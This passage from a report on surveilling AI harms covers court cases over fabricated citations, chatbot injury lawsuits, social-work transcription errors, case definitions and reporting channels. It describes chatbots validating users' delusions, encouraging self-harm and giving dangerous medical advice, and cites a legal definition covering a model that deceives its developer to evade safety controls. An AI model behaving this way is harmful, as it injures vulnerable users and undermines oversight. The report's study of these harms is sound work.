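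Fabricated citations in court filings are much firmer evidence than most of what clinicians have. Raters often disagreed about whether the Human Line Project's accounts described delusions, but anyone can check whether a cited decision exists. The faulty output is in the filing itself, and the opposing lawyer has a strong reason to check it. The judge can then order an explanation and publish the result.

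Lawyers also have an unusual incentive to admit errors. Courts may penalize them less if they do, whereas a doctor who signed a faulty AI note has no such assurance. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, quotes a US appeals court as saying that a lawyer who learns of an error should "immediately alert the court and opposing counsel" and disclose where it came from. Another appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have imposed less if she had been more forthcoming.

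But the records often don't identify the AI tool, which is an important detail for an AI company. Vaquill downloaded the database in October 2026 and counted 587 US cases that involved lawyers. In 466 of them, about 79%, the entry for the AI tool was "Implied" or "Unidentified". Social Science Space also found that most of the cases worldwide up to December 2025 did not identify the model. A judge needs to know whether the lawyer checked the fake citation, and the answer rarely depends on which product generated it. Where the database does name a tool, it is most often ChatGPT, but products made for lawyers appear too.

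Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the decisions in the database involve people representing themselves. In Vaquill's US count, they outnumbered lawyers by 885 to 587. They often use AI because they can't get a lawyer. No professional catches the error until it reaches the court, after the person has relied on it.

The problem may be easing. Robert gives Charlotin's counts for 2026 as 462 cases in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November. Charlotin attributes the fall mostly to better AI models and tools. The latest figures will rise, though, because he keeps finding older decisions. The database grew by 150 cases between 10 October and 23 November, and at most 117 of these can date from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 must be older. But that growth amounts to between three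 and four cases a day, down from about five a day since mid-May. The slowdown suggests that some of the fall is real.

Errors may also be getting harder to spot. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) cites an appeals court, which said in February that the errors are now often false quotations or false statements of law. A quick check that a case exists won't reveal that a quotation from it was invented. In September, New Mexico's highest court dealt with a more serious example, in which a lawyer's appeal against a murder conviction included police testimony that ChatGPT had invented (The Jerusalem Post, *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*). If nobody had compared the testimony with the trial record, judges might have decided the appeal on false evidence.

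Charlotin doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered. He may be right, but the database isn't enough to tell, because nobody knows how many filings involved AI or how many false ones went unchallenged.

### Lawsuits over injuries

Lawyers see other harms through clients who believe a chatbot injured them or killed a relative. These cases can bring together the chat log, the person's medical history and information about what happened to them afterwards, which are usually kept separate.

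The lawsuit over Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who killed himself, shows how much evidence of risk chat logs can contain. His parents' complaint, as described in Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, alleges that Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT 1,275 times. It also alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. If so, the company had strong signs of danger while he was alive, without any report from a teacher or doctor.

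OpenAI used the same chat history in its defence. It said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot he'd had suicidal thoughts for several years before he started using it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). Both sides' figures could be accurate, but each side chose the ones that helped its case. Only someone with the full log could judge how the messages directing him to help related to the harmful ones.

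Some recent lawsuits concern medical advice from chatbots. In such cases, a doctor might treat the injury without learning that the patient had consulted a chatbot. In July 2026 a former pastor in Florida sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had discouraged him from getting help for symptoms that preceded a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. OpenAI says its chatbot is not meant to replace medical professionals, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*.

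In October, a man in Washington state alleged that ChatGPT had helped him choose medicines and doses and reassured him when he ignored his doctor, before he went into hospital with mental health problems (CBS News, *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*). In another October case, a couple alleged that ChatGPT had designed a schedule for their daughter to come off the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping her alive (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). No court has yet decided whether these allegations are true.

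The lawsuits are slow as early warnings. The man in Washington went into hospital in 2025 and sued in October 2026. On 3 February 2026, the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) brought 12 ChatGPT injury cases together but paused them, including motions about what evidence each side must hand over, until a trial judge took over. The plaintiffs' lawyers expected to go through terabytes of data, so the most useful evidence may take years to come out, and a settlement could keep it private.

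Plaintiffs' lawyers know of more alleged harms than the public does. Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, reports that in July there were about two dozen suits over suicide and other self-harm, and that plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50. They must have known of roughly 25 alleged injuries that were not yet public. Legal privilege protects most of what those clients told them. Two of the firms had also told the California court that they represented several families with unfiled claims against Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots. Outside the AI companies, a few specialist firms may well hold the largest collections of severe cases with full chat logs.

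These collections are highly selected. A firm is more likely to take a case if the injury is severe, the chat log has survived and the family is willing to go to court. A person who lost a job or a marriage after months of chatbot advice will find it harder to get a lawyer.

The number of lawsuits is also a poor guide to the number of harms. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that on 2 September 2026, people who had been present at a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, filed 30 complaints against OpenAI and its chief executive, all concerning that one attack. Six weeks later, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on the same day, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged suicide, violence and delusions and had given dangerous medical advice. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found large identical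 passages in the eight complaints, so they can't count as eight independent observations.

One advantage of a lawsuit over a doctor's letter is that the company has to answer it. In *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), OpenAI responds publicly by pointing to parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users. But once a company is in court, its lawyers have reasons to admit as little as possible.

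### Social workers

Social workers are most likely to notice faults in AI tools that they use themselves, such as transcription tools, which record a visit or meeting, turn the speech into text and draft the case note. In the UK, 85 local authorities use these tools in social care, according to Ada Lovelace Institute research cited by the Christian charity CARE (2026). The Institute, which studies the social effects of AI and data, reports on its *Transcribing trust* project page that the prime minister, Keir Starmer, said AI tools could almost halve social workers' paperwork.

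The Institute published the main study of how these tools work in practice in February 2026. According to CASCAIDr (2026), which gives legal advice on social care, the Institute's researchers interviewed 39 social workers and managers across 17 local authorities in England and Scotland between spring and autumn 2025. Many of the social workers were enthusiastic and said they saved time and could pay more attention to the person in front of them.

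CARE reports that false warnings of suicidal thoughts have appeared in official records. These errors can do lasting harm. If a note wrongly records that a mother talked about killing herself, she may not know about it, but the next social worker may read it before meeting her, and a court may see it when deciding where her children should live.

The social worker was in the room, so they can compare the draft with what they remember, which a psychiatrist can't do with a patient's chat. This works only if they read the draft carefully and soon. Parker (2026), a member of the Institute's staff, warns in *Scribe and prejudice?* of potentially serious consequences if nobody reviews the output properly. But careful checking takes up some of the time the tool is meant to save, and an overworked social worker may start to skim after the first 50 drafts turn out fine.

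If an error gets through, the person who signed the note gets the blame. Information for Practice's *Social workers fully accountable for use of AI tools* (2026) summarises the study as finding that social workers are fully responsible for these tools despite a lack of training and guidance. This gives them a reason to check for errors, but also a reason to keep quiet about them, like the doctor who signs a faulty note.

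Most errors that social workers catch probably go unrecorded too, because the natural thing to do with a bad draft is to correct it and go on to the next visit. If councils kept a sample of drafts and compared them with the final notes, they would have an error rate, which 39 interviews can't provide. The Institute found little sign of such work and called current approaches to evaluation "limited and light-touch", according to Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks*.

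Professionals do share some experience informally. When the study came out, CELCIS, a Scottish centre for children's care, held a webinar where one of its researchers and the head of social work in Dumfries and Galloway spoke. A manager who attended could then check their own council's notes, but a webinar doesn't give a supplier a list of faults to fix.

Some child protection agencies also use software that scores families for risk. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, for example, has used it for calls about possible abuse or neglect. A social worker who visits a family with a high score can see if the score seems wrong. If a mistakenly low score leads the agency not to visit, no social worker is there to notice. Reports from social workers would tend to reveal false alarms but miss the children the software overlooked. To find those children, an agency would also need to follow up a sample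 of low-scoring families.

### How the professions compare

| Profession | Contact with the harm | Access to what the AI produced | Existing habit of reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers | Early and frequent, including with pupils who come to no harm | Sometimes for deepfakes, rarely for chatbots | Strong, but to a safeguarding lead |
| Lawyers checking citations | Direct, usually before the court decides | Full, because it is in the filing | Strong, to the court and the other side |
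| Lawyers in injury cases | Late, and mostly with severe cases | Often the full chat log | Through a public complaint, if the client sues |
| Social workers | Direct, in their own records | Full, while they have the draft | Unclear; many probably just correct the note |

Teachers are in the best position to give an early warning about consumer chatbots, but they have the weakest evidence about what the chatbot did. Injury lawyers have stronger evidence in the form of chat logs, but they are poorly placed to warn early. A teacher's concern about a pupil would be far more useful alongside the chat log, but usually the two are combined only if the family sues.

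The evidence on invented citations is good, but the rest is much thinner. The school figures come from American surveys that mix what pupils did with what they heard about others, and there seem to be no national counts of the AI-related concerns that reach safeguarding leads. The evidence on social work notes comes largely from one interview study. The argument above about risk scores concerns what social workers could notice, not what they have reported.

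## What should count as a case?

Psychiatrists, teachers and social workers need to agree on what counts as a case before anyone can usefully add up their observations. Epidemiologists do this with a case definition, which is a set of written criteria for whether an observation counts. For AI harms, the criteria have to cover what happened to the person, what contact they had with an AI system, and how much evidence of each is enough.

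### Broad and narrow definitions

A case definition can go wrong by leaving out true cases or by letting in false ones, and fixing one problem usually makes the other worse. Suppose a clinic has 1,000 patients, and chatbots have really worsened the delusions of 20 of them. A broad definition counts every patient who has delusions and mentions using a chatbot. It picks out 95 people, including 19 of the 20. A narrow definition also requires a chat log in which the chatbot agrees with the delusion. It picks out six people, five of them true cases. Two ratios describe the difference:

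sensitivity = true cases counted / all true cases

positive predictive value = true cases counted / everyone counted

The broad definition has a sensitivity of 95% but a predictive value of 20%, while the narrow definition has a sensitivity of 25% and a predictive value of 83%.

Early warning systems usually start with a broad definition because false cases are easier to correct than missed ones. The clinic can ask the 95 patients more questions and drop the 76 who don't belong, but it can't go back to the 15 true cases that went unrecorded under the narrow definition. A broad definition creates extra work, though, and staff who spend their time on false alarms may lose patience with the scheme.

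A broad case definition can also hide a problem. If Lenz had counted every birth defect instead of only phocomelia, he would have mixed thalidomide's victims with many babies whose defects had other causes. A sensible compromise is to collect reports broadly but record enough detail for analysts to apply a narrower definition later. If the definition changes, analysts can recount the old reports so that they don't mistake the change for a rise in harm.

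The wording mattered a great deal at Vanderbilt, where only 28 of the 73 patients left after screening counted as cases. The raters there agreed on 86% of classifications, more often than the raters who looked for delusions in the Human Line Project's accounts. But Bergson and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has clinically validated their rating system.

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) recommends writing the definition of a case as a question with four parts: among these subjects, exposed in this way, how many of these events happen in this period? If the subjects are teenagers and the event is a completed suicide assisted by a chatbot, few reports will match fully, but many will match in part because they concern an adult or an attempted suicide. A large number of partial matches suggests that the question is too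 narrow.

They also tried a question about conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 12 matching entries for 2025 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection built mainly from news reports. Six concerned individuals, three were safety tests, and three combined many cases. The estimated total was between 10,014 and 110,025 conversations, presumably because the combined entries included a statement from OpenAI about user numbers. So the same 12 entries contain six individual cases or up to 110,025 harmful conversations, depending on the unit. For a clinician, the natural unit is one episode of illness in one person.

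### Three official definitions

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm can be to health, property, communities, the environment, critical infrastructure or people's rights. If an event could have caused such harm but didn't, the OECD calls it an AI hazard.

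The EU AI Act uses a narrower term, "serious incident", for an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), the harm must be one that would not, or probably would not, have happened in that form without the incident.

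*California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, concentrates on catastrophes. A "critical safety incident" can be a death or injury that follows the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) or a loss of control over the model, or it can be harm from a "catastrophic risk". That means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident in which a model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escapes control. The last type of critical safety incident, which doesn't require an injury, is a model deceiving its developer to get round safety controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

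Three examples show how these definitions differ in practice. In the first, a chatbot reinforces a man's delusion over several weeks until he needs hospital treatment. In the second, a transcription tool adds a false statement about suicidal thoughts to a mother's child-protection record. In the third, software recommends ten times the right dose of a medicine, and a pharmacist notices the error before the patient takes it.

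| Example | OECD "AI incident" | EU "serious incident" | California "critical safety incident" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delusion reinforced over weeks | Yes, if the chatbot contributed | Yes, if he probably would not have become so ill without it | No |
| False statement in a child-protection note | Probably, as a breach of rights | Probably not for a single note | No |
| Dosing error caught in time | No, but it is an "AI hazard" | No | No |

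The delusion fits the OECD definition well because a "series of events" can last for weeks. It could also be serious enough for the EU definition, since the European Commission lists hospital admission and psychological illness that disrupts daily life. But the reporting duty in its guidance applies only to systems the Act classes as high-risk, and a general-purpose chatbot used at home usually isn't one. (Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty, which the guidance doesn't cover.) The rules for high-risk systems start to apply only in December 2027, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, since updated).

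The child-protection note is harder to classify. European data protection law requires personal records to be accurate, so a false entry might breach a law that protects fundamental rights. The Act doesn't require such a breach to be serious, but the Commission's draft interpretation would require reports only of infringements that significantly interfere with rights on a large scale. A social worker who finds one false entry can't know whether the same fault has affected hundreds of families. Someone would have to collect individual cases to find out.

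The dosing error is not an incident under any of the three definitions, though it may be the most useful of the examples to an engineer. The faulty output still exists, nobody has been hurt, and the pharmacist has little reason to hide it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) points out that older high-risk industries routinely monitor near misses, while AI has no widely used equivalent.

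Legislators wrote the EU and California definitions to decide when a company must report. There are good reasons to keep that duty narrow, and the Commission worries that authorities would otherwise receive many reports that need no action. But professionals need a lower threshold. The AI Incident Database's would suit them better because it accepts any "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated. All three examples would qualify without anyone having to prove the cause first. The AIAAIC Repository, another public collection, defines an incident as a sudden event that becomes public, so the slowly growing delusion wouldn't count as one even if a newspaper reported it.

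Trials of chatbots offer little help in defining a case more precisely in medical terms. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 studies and found that few monitored adverse events systematically. Known failures included missed suicidal thoughts. The MHRA's *Report on Adverse Event (AE) reporting in digital mental health technologies (DMHTs)* (2025) cites an earlier review of all kinds of digital mental health tools, in which only 26% of trials reported adverse events in their main publication. Those trials also differed in how they decided whether an event was serious and whether the tool had caused it. If a trial doesn't define harm or look for it, a report of no harm doesn't show that the tool is safe.

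### What a report needs

A drug report must have an identifiable reporter, an identifiable patient, a suspect product and an event, and all four requirements can be adapted to AI.

An analyst should be able to contact the reporter with questions. The reporter's job also matters, because a psychiatrist can diagnose a delusion but a teacher can only describe a change in behaviour.

For AI, "patient" has to mean the affected person, who may never have used the product. The mother in the child-protection example had no contact with the transcription tool. A patient can be "identifiable" without being named. In drug reporting, an age, sex or set of initials can be enough to show that a real person exists. Such details also help analysts notice when a psychiatrist and a school have reported the same teenager.

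A report must identify the suspect product more specifically than "a chatbot". This requirement alone would exclude much of the evidence so far, including most of the American court cases in which lawyers relied on invented citations. At Vanderbilt, staff recorded ChatGPT as the product for 15 of the 28 patients whose psychosis worsened.

An adverse event must have affected a person. An alarming chat log with no known effect on anyone is evidence of a faulty product, and the developer would probably want to see it, but it isn't an adverse event. The three safety tests among the 2025 entries that Mengesha and colleagues counted are like such a chat log.

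A report can meet all four requirements and still be hard to use. The bromism case met them, but the doctors could only guess which version of ChatGPT their patient had used. Drug reports have similar gaps. *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance* (2026) describes an AI system for assessing drug reports and gives the example of a seven-year-old girl who had a nosebleed after an injection of icatibant, a drug for hereditary swelling attacks. The report includes her weight and the date of the nosebleed, but not the dates of treatment, the outcome, or whether the problem went away when she stopped the drug.

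For AI, the most important addition is the model's version. A medicine normally keeps the same formula for years, but a chatbot can change overnight under the same name. Patients may not know which version they used, so the report should include the exact dates of use, which often allow the developer to identify it. The dates also help show whether heavy use began before or after the first symptoms. Daily hours of use and any breaks are also useful to record.

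Memory and settings can change what a chatbot writes. Shah and Morrin found no sign in their patient's transcript that he had asked ChatGPT to be so supportive, but they couldn't rule out that he had done so in another chat they didn't have. A report should therefore mention any custom instructions and whether the chatbot could draw on earlier conversations.

A full transcript is much better than a few screenshots. In the London conversation, ChatGPT advised the man to get enough sleep and not to leave his job without a plan, but it also told him that he had "completed Level 1 of Enlightenment". A few selected messages could make the chatbot look either sensible or reckless. The developer needs to see both kinds of message to work out why the good advice didn't prevail.

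The form's wording also matters. The Human Line Project's form for relatives asked whether the person had described the AI as conscious, alive or real, according to the survey items published by Morrin and colleagues. This question may have helped make that belief the most common theme in the accounts. Starting the form with an open question about what happened would reduce this problem.

California's law requires much less. A report of a critical safety incident must contain the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. The required items don't include the model's version, a transcript or the length of use.

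### Judging whether the AI contributed

A causality assessment is a structured judgement of how likely a product is to have contributed to the harm in one case. A common scale for drugs comes from the World Health Organization (WHO) and UMC, the centre that screens WHO's database. The review *Causality, Severity, Preventability and Predictability Assessments Scales for Adverse Drug Reactions* describes the scale as practical and reliable. The scale's four main grades appear below, based on the definitions in *The West Africa Lassa fever Consortium pre-positioned protocol*, a plan for a drug trial.

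| Grade | Timing | Other explanations | After stopping the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | Plausible | Disease or other drugs cannot explain the event | Plausible response, with recurrence on restarting if needed |
| Probable | Reasonable | Unlikely | Clinically reasonable response |
| Possible | Reasonable | Disease or other drugs could explain the event | May be unknown or unclear |
| Unlikely | Makes a link improbable | Plausible | Not needed |

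A "certain" rating also requires the event to be a specific, recognised medical condition or drug effect. Two further categories cover reports that the assessor cannot grade. A report is "conditional" while the assessor waits for more data, and "unassessable" if the information is inadequate or contradictory and nobody can add to it.

Dechallenge means stopping the drug to see whether the patient improves, and rechallenge means starting it again to see whether the problem returns. If a rash clears whenever a patient stops a drug and returns whenever they restart it, coincidence is unlikely. *Normative Application of Xiyanping Injection*, a review of adverse reactions to an injection used in China, uses both terms in its definitions of the grades. The "probable" grade requires a reasonable response to dechallenge but does not require rechallenge.

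Researchers have used the scale for treatments other than drugs. *Safety Profile of Thread-Embedding Acupuncture* applied it to a procedure in which practitioners leave threads under the skin. The reviewers counted an event only if its grade was at least "possible", and took withdrawal of the treatment into account only where that made sense. For whole-body reactions, they looked for onset during or immediately after the procedure. Chatbot use rarely has such a clear starting point. Someone may use a chatbot harmlessly for a year before the conversations gradually become stranger.

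Dechallenge is also less informative for delusions than for a rash. A delusion may persist for weeks after the person stops using the chatbot, even if the chatbot helped start it. Improvement is ambiguous too, because a person who becomes ill enough to lose access to a chatbot usually receives treatment at the same time.

Assessing some AI harms takes more than one judgement. In the bromism case, laboratory tests showed that bromide had poisoned the man, but only his own account linked his use of bromide to ChatGPT. Professional tools also often cause harm in steps. The MHRA's *Identifying adverse incidents for Software as a Medical Device* warns that the most likely kind of harm is indirect, through decisions people make using the software. One of its examples is a clinical calculator that gives a wrong result, so a patient is prescribed the wrong amount of medicine. An assessor would ask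 whether the output was wrong and whether anyone relied on it. If the hospital has kept the output, both questions are easier to answer than why a person became psychotic.

### A psychosis that came back

Pierre and colleagues describe one of the few published cases with something like a rechallenge. The UCSF patient, a 26-year-old medical professional, thought her dead brother had left a digital version of himself. She had depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, and was taking venlafaxine, an antidepressant, and methylphenidate, a stimulant. She had never had psychosis or mania. She understood how language models work, but had never used a chatbot.

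She began using GPT-4o after 36 hours on call without sleep. Over another sleepless night, she pressed it for information about her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, and told it to use "magical realism energy". It told her she wasn't crazy and was "at the edge of something". A few hours later she entered a psychiatric hospital, agitated and believing she could communicate with her brother.

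Her doctors paused the stimulant, reduced the antidepressant and tried three antipsychotics in turn. She recovered on the third, cariprazine, and went home after seven days. Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the cariprazine and restarted the stimulant and antidepressant. She went back to ChatGPT, named it Alfred after Batman's butler, and asked it for a form of therapy. Her account had moved automatically to GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". Three months later, after losing sleep during air travel, she again believed she was in contact with her brother, and also that ChatGPT was taking over her phone. She returned to hospital, restarted cariprazine and went home after three days without lasting delusions.

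She recovered during a break from the chatbot and became ill again after going back to it, but four other things changed at the same time. This makes the apparent positive dechallenge and positive rechallenge hard to interpret.

| Factor | Before the first episode | During recovery | Before the second episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot use | Heavy, with GPT-4o | Apparently stopped | Heavy, with GPT-5 |
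| Stimulant | Taking it | Paused | Taking it again |
| Antidepressant | Taking it | Reduced | Taking it again |
| Antipsychotic | None | Started | Stopped |
| Sleep | Very little | Presumably better | Very little |

Every row changes in the direction we would expect if that factor mattered, so the pattern can't separate the chatbot's effect from the effects of the stimulant, the antidepressant, the missing antipsychotic or the loss of sleep. People with a psychotic illness often relapse after stopping an antipsychotic, and her doctors also wanted to rule out bipolar disorder, which could explain both episodes.

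There are some reasons to suspect the chatbot. She had been taking the stimulant and antidepressant before the first episode, whereas the chatbot was new to her. The log shows it encouraging the belief only hours before she reached hospital. But lack of sleep also came before both episodes, and each time the sleeplessness began for an outside reason. She spent one of those nights talking to the chatbot, though, so it may have done some of its harm by keeping her awake.

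On the drug scale, "possible" is the safest grade. The timing is reasonable, but her illness, her medicines and her lack of sleep could also explain what happened. An assessor who gave more weight to the chat log might choose "probable", but would have to argue that the other explanations were unlikely. Pierre and colleagues conclude only that new psychosis can emerge "in the setting of" immersive chatbot use.

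If a patient relapsed after returning to a chatbot, with no change in medicines or sleep, that would be much stronger evidence. Doctors couldn't ethically arrange this, but some patients will go back to chatbots on their own. If reports recorded the dates of every change in treatment, analysts could look for patients whose chatbot use was the only thing that had changed.

### A draft definition

The following definition of AI-associated delusions is an illustration. No professional body has adopted or tested it, and the four-week limit is arbitrary.

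- Suspected case: someone who knows the person, or the person themselves, reports a new or stronger belief that seems delusional. It appeared during repeated chatbot use or within four weeks of it.
- Probable case: in addition, a qualified clinician has diagnosed a delusion. The report names the product, and its dates show that chatbot use began before the delusion appeared or got worse.
- Confirmed case: in addition, a transcript shows the chatbot endorsing or developing the belief before or while it got worse. Someone other than the reporter has read the transcript.

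People who have delusions about AI but haven't used a chatbot don't count as cases at any level, which excludes 28 of the Vanderbilt patients. Near misses would need a separate category, as would a worrying transcript from someone who stayed well.

The levels describe how well the evidence documents a delusion and the chatbot's involvement in it. They don't measure how likely it is that the chatbot caused the delusion, which needs a separate causality grade. Journalists could easily misunderstand "confirmed", so "documented" might be a better name for the highest level.

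Most of the accounts sent to the Human Line Project could reach only the lowest level, because fewer than a third mention a health professional. They would still count, which is why the lowest level is broad. The UCSF patient would be a confirmed case with a causality grade of "possible".

The London man who took psilocybin is a harder test. Clinicians diagnosed grandiose delusions, and the transcript shows his claims growing as he talked to ChatGPT. When he asked whether he had created a parallel universe, it replied that he might be "at the frontier of human consciousness". He seems to qualify as a confirmed case, though Shah and Morrin mainly suspect the drugs and call any contribution from the chatbot speculative.

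It seems better to keep him as a case and record the drugs than to exclude everyone who had recently taken a drug that can cause psychosis. That exclusion would also remove the UCSF patient, because of her stimulant, and analysts could never find out whether chatbots are especially dangerous in combination with such drugs. If he is kept, a causality assessor could grade the chatbot as an "unlikely" cause of his original episode, since the conversation began after he took the drugs, and as a "possible" cause of its getting worse.

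His refusal of the antipsychotic olanzapine, for which he cited the chatbot's advice, needs a third judgement. He agreed to take the drug after he was admitted to a ward where his care plan banned ChatGPT. This looks like a successful dechallenge, but his recent detention and the care he received from staff could also explain the change. Later, in a private hospital, he refused olanzapine again, apparently while still limiting his chatbot use. The chatbot may well have influenced the first refusal, but he evidently had other reasons for not wanting the drug.

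If a chatbot talked someone out of taking an antipsychotic without encouraging any delusion, that person wouldn't count at any level of the draft definition, although the consequences could be just as serious. A reporting form built around this definition would also need a space for harms its designers hadn't thought of.

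## Where can a professional send a report today?

Suppose a psychiatrist treats a man in his thirties with no history of mental illness. Over six weeks of late-night conversations, a general-purpose chatbot agreed with his growing belief that his employer was sending him coded messages, and he spent 12 days in hospital. He has since recovered and given her the full transcript, with permission to pass it on. Few clinicians have evidence this good, but whether anyone will take her report still depends mostly on where she works and how the company describes its product.

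### In the UK

She would probably think of the Yellow Card scheme first. MHRA guidance for organisations that use medical technology gives three criteria for a reportable incident: an event occurred, someone suspects a device contributed to it, and it led or might have led to death or a serious decline in someone's health. Her case would meet all three if the chatbot were a medical device.

The chatbot almost certainly isn't a medical device. The MHRA said in a January 2026 press release that a digital mental health tool can count as a device if, for example, its maker claims that it diagnoses, treats or manages a mental health condition. Such a tool must display a CE or UKCA safety mark, and she can look it up in a public register. In the press release, the MHRA invites Yellow Card reports only about "regulated" tools. Companies that sell general-purpose chatbots usually avoid medical claims,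 so their products fall outside the scheme. Her report would be in scope if the man had received the same messages from an app sold as a treatment for anxiety.

The MHRA has been trying to get more reports about the products it does regulate. The January press release announced free training resources that explain to health, social care and education staff how to recognise a regulated tool and report a problem. According to the MHRA's *Digital Mental Health Technology* page, the agency has also edited the Yellow Card website to make it clearer that people can report these tools there. In a June newsletter, the MHRA (2026) asked readers to share the training resources. This may help a teacher or social worker who thought the scheme was only for doctors and drugs, but the scheme still doesn't cover the psychiatrist's chatbot.

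### In the European Union

If the psychiatrist works in Dublin, the EU AI Act applies. Article 73, its best-known reporting rule, puts the main duty on the developer (the "provider" in the Act), so she can't file a report under it. A developer must report a serious incident to the national authority within 15 days of becoming aware of it, or within 10 days if somebody has died. The limit is two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which broadly means a breach of EU law that affects people in several countries. The European Commission's *Article 73* page gives the current wording.

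The developer can send an incomplete report first and finish it later. It must then investigate, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the cause. The authority has seven days from the notification to take appropriate measures.

These time limits start when the developer, or in some cases the deployer, learns of the incident. When the harm is discovered in a clinic, the company may not learn of it until a clinician writes to it.

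Article 73 doesn't cover her patient, because a chatbot used at home usually isn't a high-risk system under the Act. Nobody seems to have to comply with the article yet, either. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a set of amendments that came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the rules that decide which systems are high-risk. They now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as education and employment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

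The amendments did not postpone Article 73 itself, and the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* says that duties they don't address keep their original dates. But a duty on developers of high-risk systems can hardly bind anyone before the rules for classifying those systems apply. The same is true of Article 72, which requires these developers to monitor their products after sale. In the summer of 2026, the Commission had still not published the final guidance on Article 73 that was due in August 2025, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

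Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, including those behind the main chatbots, have a separate duty. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires them to track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models (quoted in act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*).

Companies that sign a voluntary Code of Practice must give users and other outsiders a clear way to report incidents, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). They must also look for incidents in the media, research papers and incident databases. They have between 2 and 15 days to notify the authorities, depending on how severe the incident is. They must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

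So in Dublin, the psychiatrist may do best to write to the developer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the Code (Meta refused), and a documented 12-day hospital stay should at least make a signatory consider whether it has to tell the AI Office. But the company makes that decision itself, and if it concludes that the chatbot probably didn't contribute, the AI Office may never hear about the patient.

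A professional may also struggle to find the right form. OpenAI's *Submit an EU AI Act inquiry* page takes copyright complaints and requests for model documentation, and it directs people with a security issue or incident to a policy on reporting vulnerabilities.

She can also report to the AI Office herself through a new channel. CADE's *European Commission introduces new channels for reporting AI Act violations* describes a complaints tool for the public, alongside separate channels for whistleblowers and for companies that build on another company's model. Latvijas Banka, the Latvian central bank, explains that a complainant needs no professional connection to the company. The tool mainly covers AI systems, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, whose developer or another company in the same group also made the underlying model.

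However, the tool is for complaints about breaches of the AI Act, and an injury is not in itself a breach. The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* page requires the country where the incident occurred and a detailed description of the alleged infringement. It excludes complaints about Articles 53 to 55, which contain the main duties of general-purpose model developers. The Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* accepts those complaints, but only from companies that build on such models. If the developer ignored her letter and never reported the case under Article 55, she couldn't use either form to complain about that.

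She would have to find another rule that the chatbot might have broken, such as Article 5 of the Act, which bans manipulative techniques that cause significant harm. A lawyer might be able to argue from the transcript that the chatbot broke it, but a busy psychiatrist probably wouldn't try.

If she did, the AI Office could use its powers under the amended Act to demand information or inspect premises, even before opening a formal investigation. It could also order a company to keep relevant data, which might save chat logs that the company would otherwise delete. But the Office may also do nothing. It has four months to tell a national authority whether it will take up a case, but the amendments set no similar deadline for answering an individual.

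For that reason, she might do better to complain to the Irish authorities and ask them to refer the case. Any person can complain to a national authority about a breach, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85* page, and the European Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act* page calls such complaints essential to enforcement. A national authority needs well-founded reasons to suspect a breach before it can ask the AI Office to act, and it must send the request through its country's official contact point. By the summer of 2026, Ireland, Italy and a few other countries had named a contact point, but the Future of Privacy Forum found that most had not.

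### In the United States

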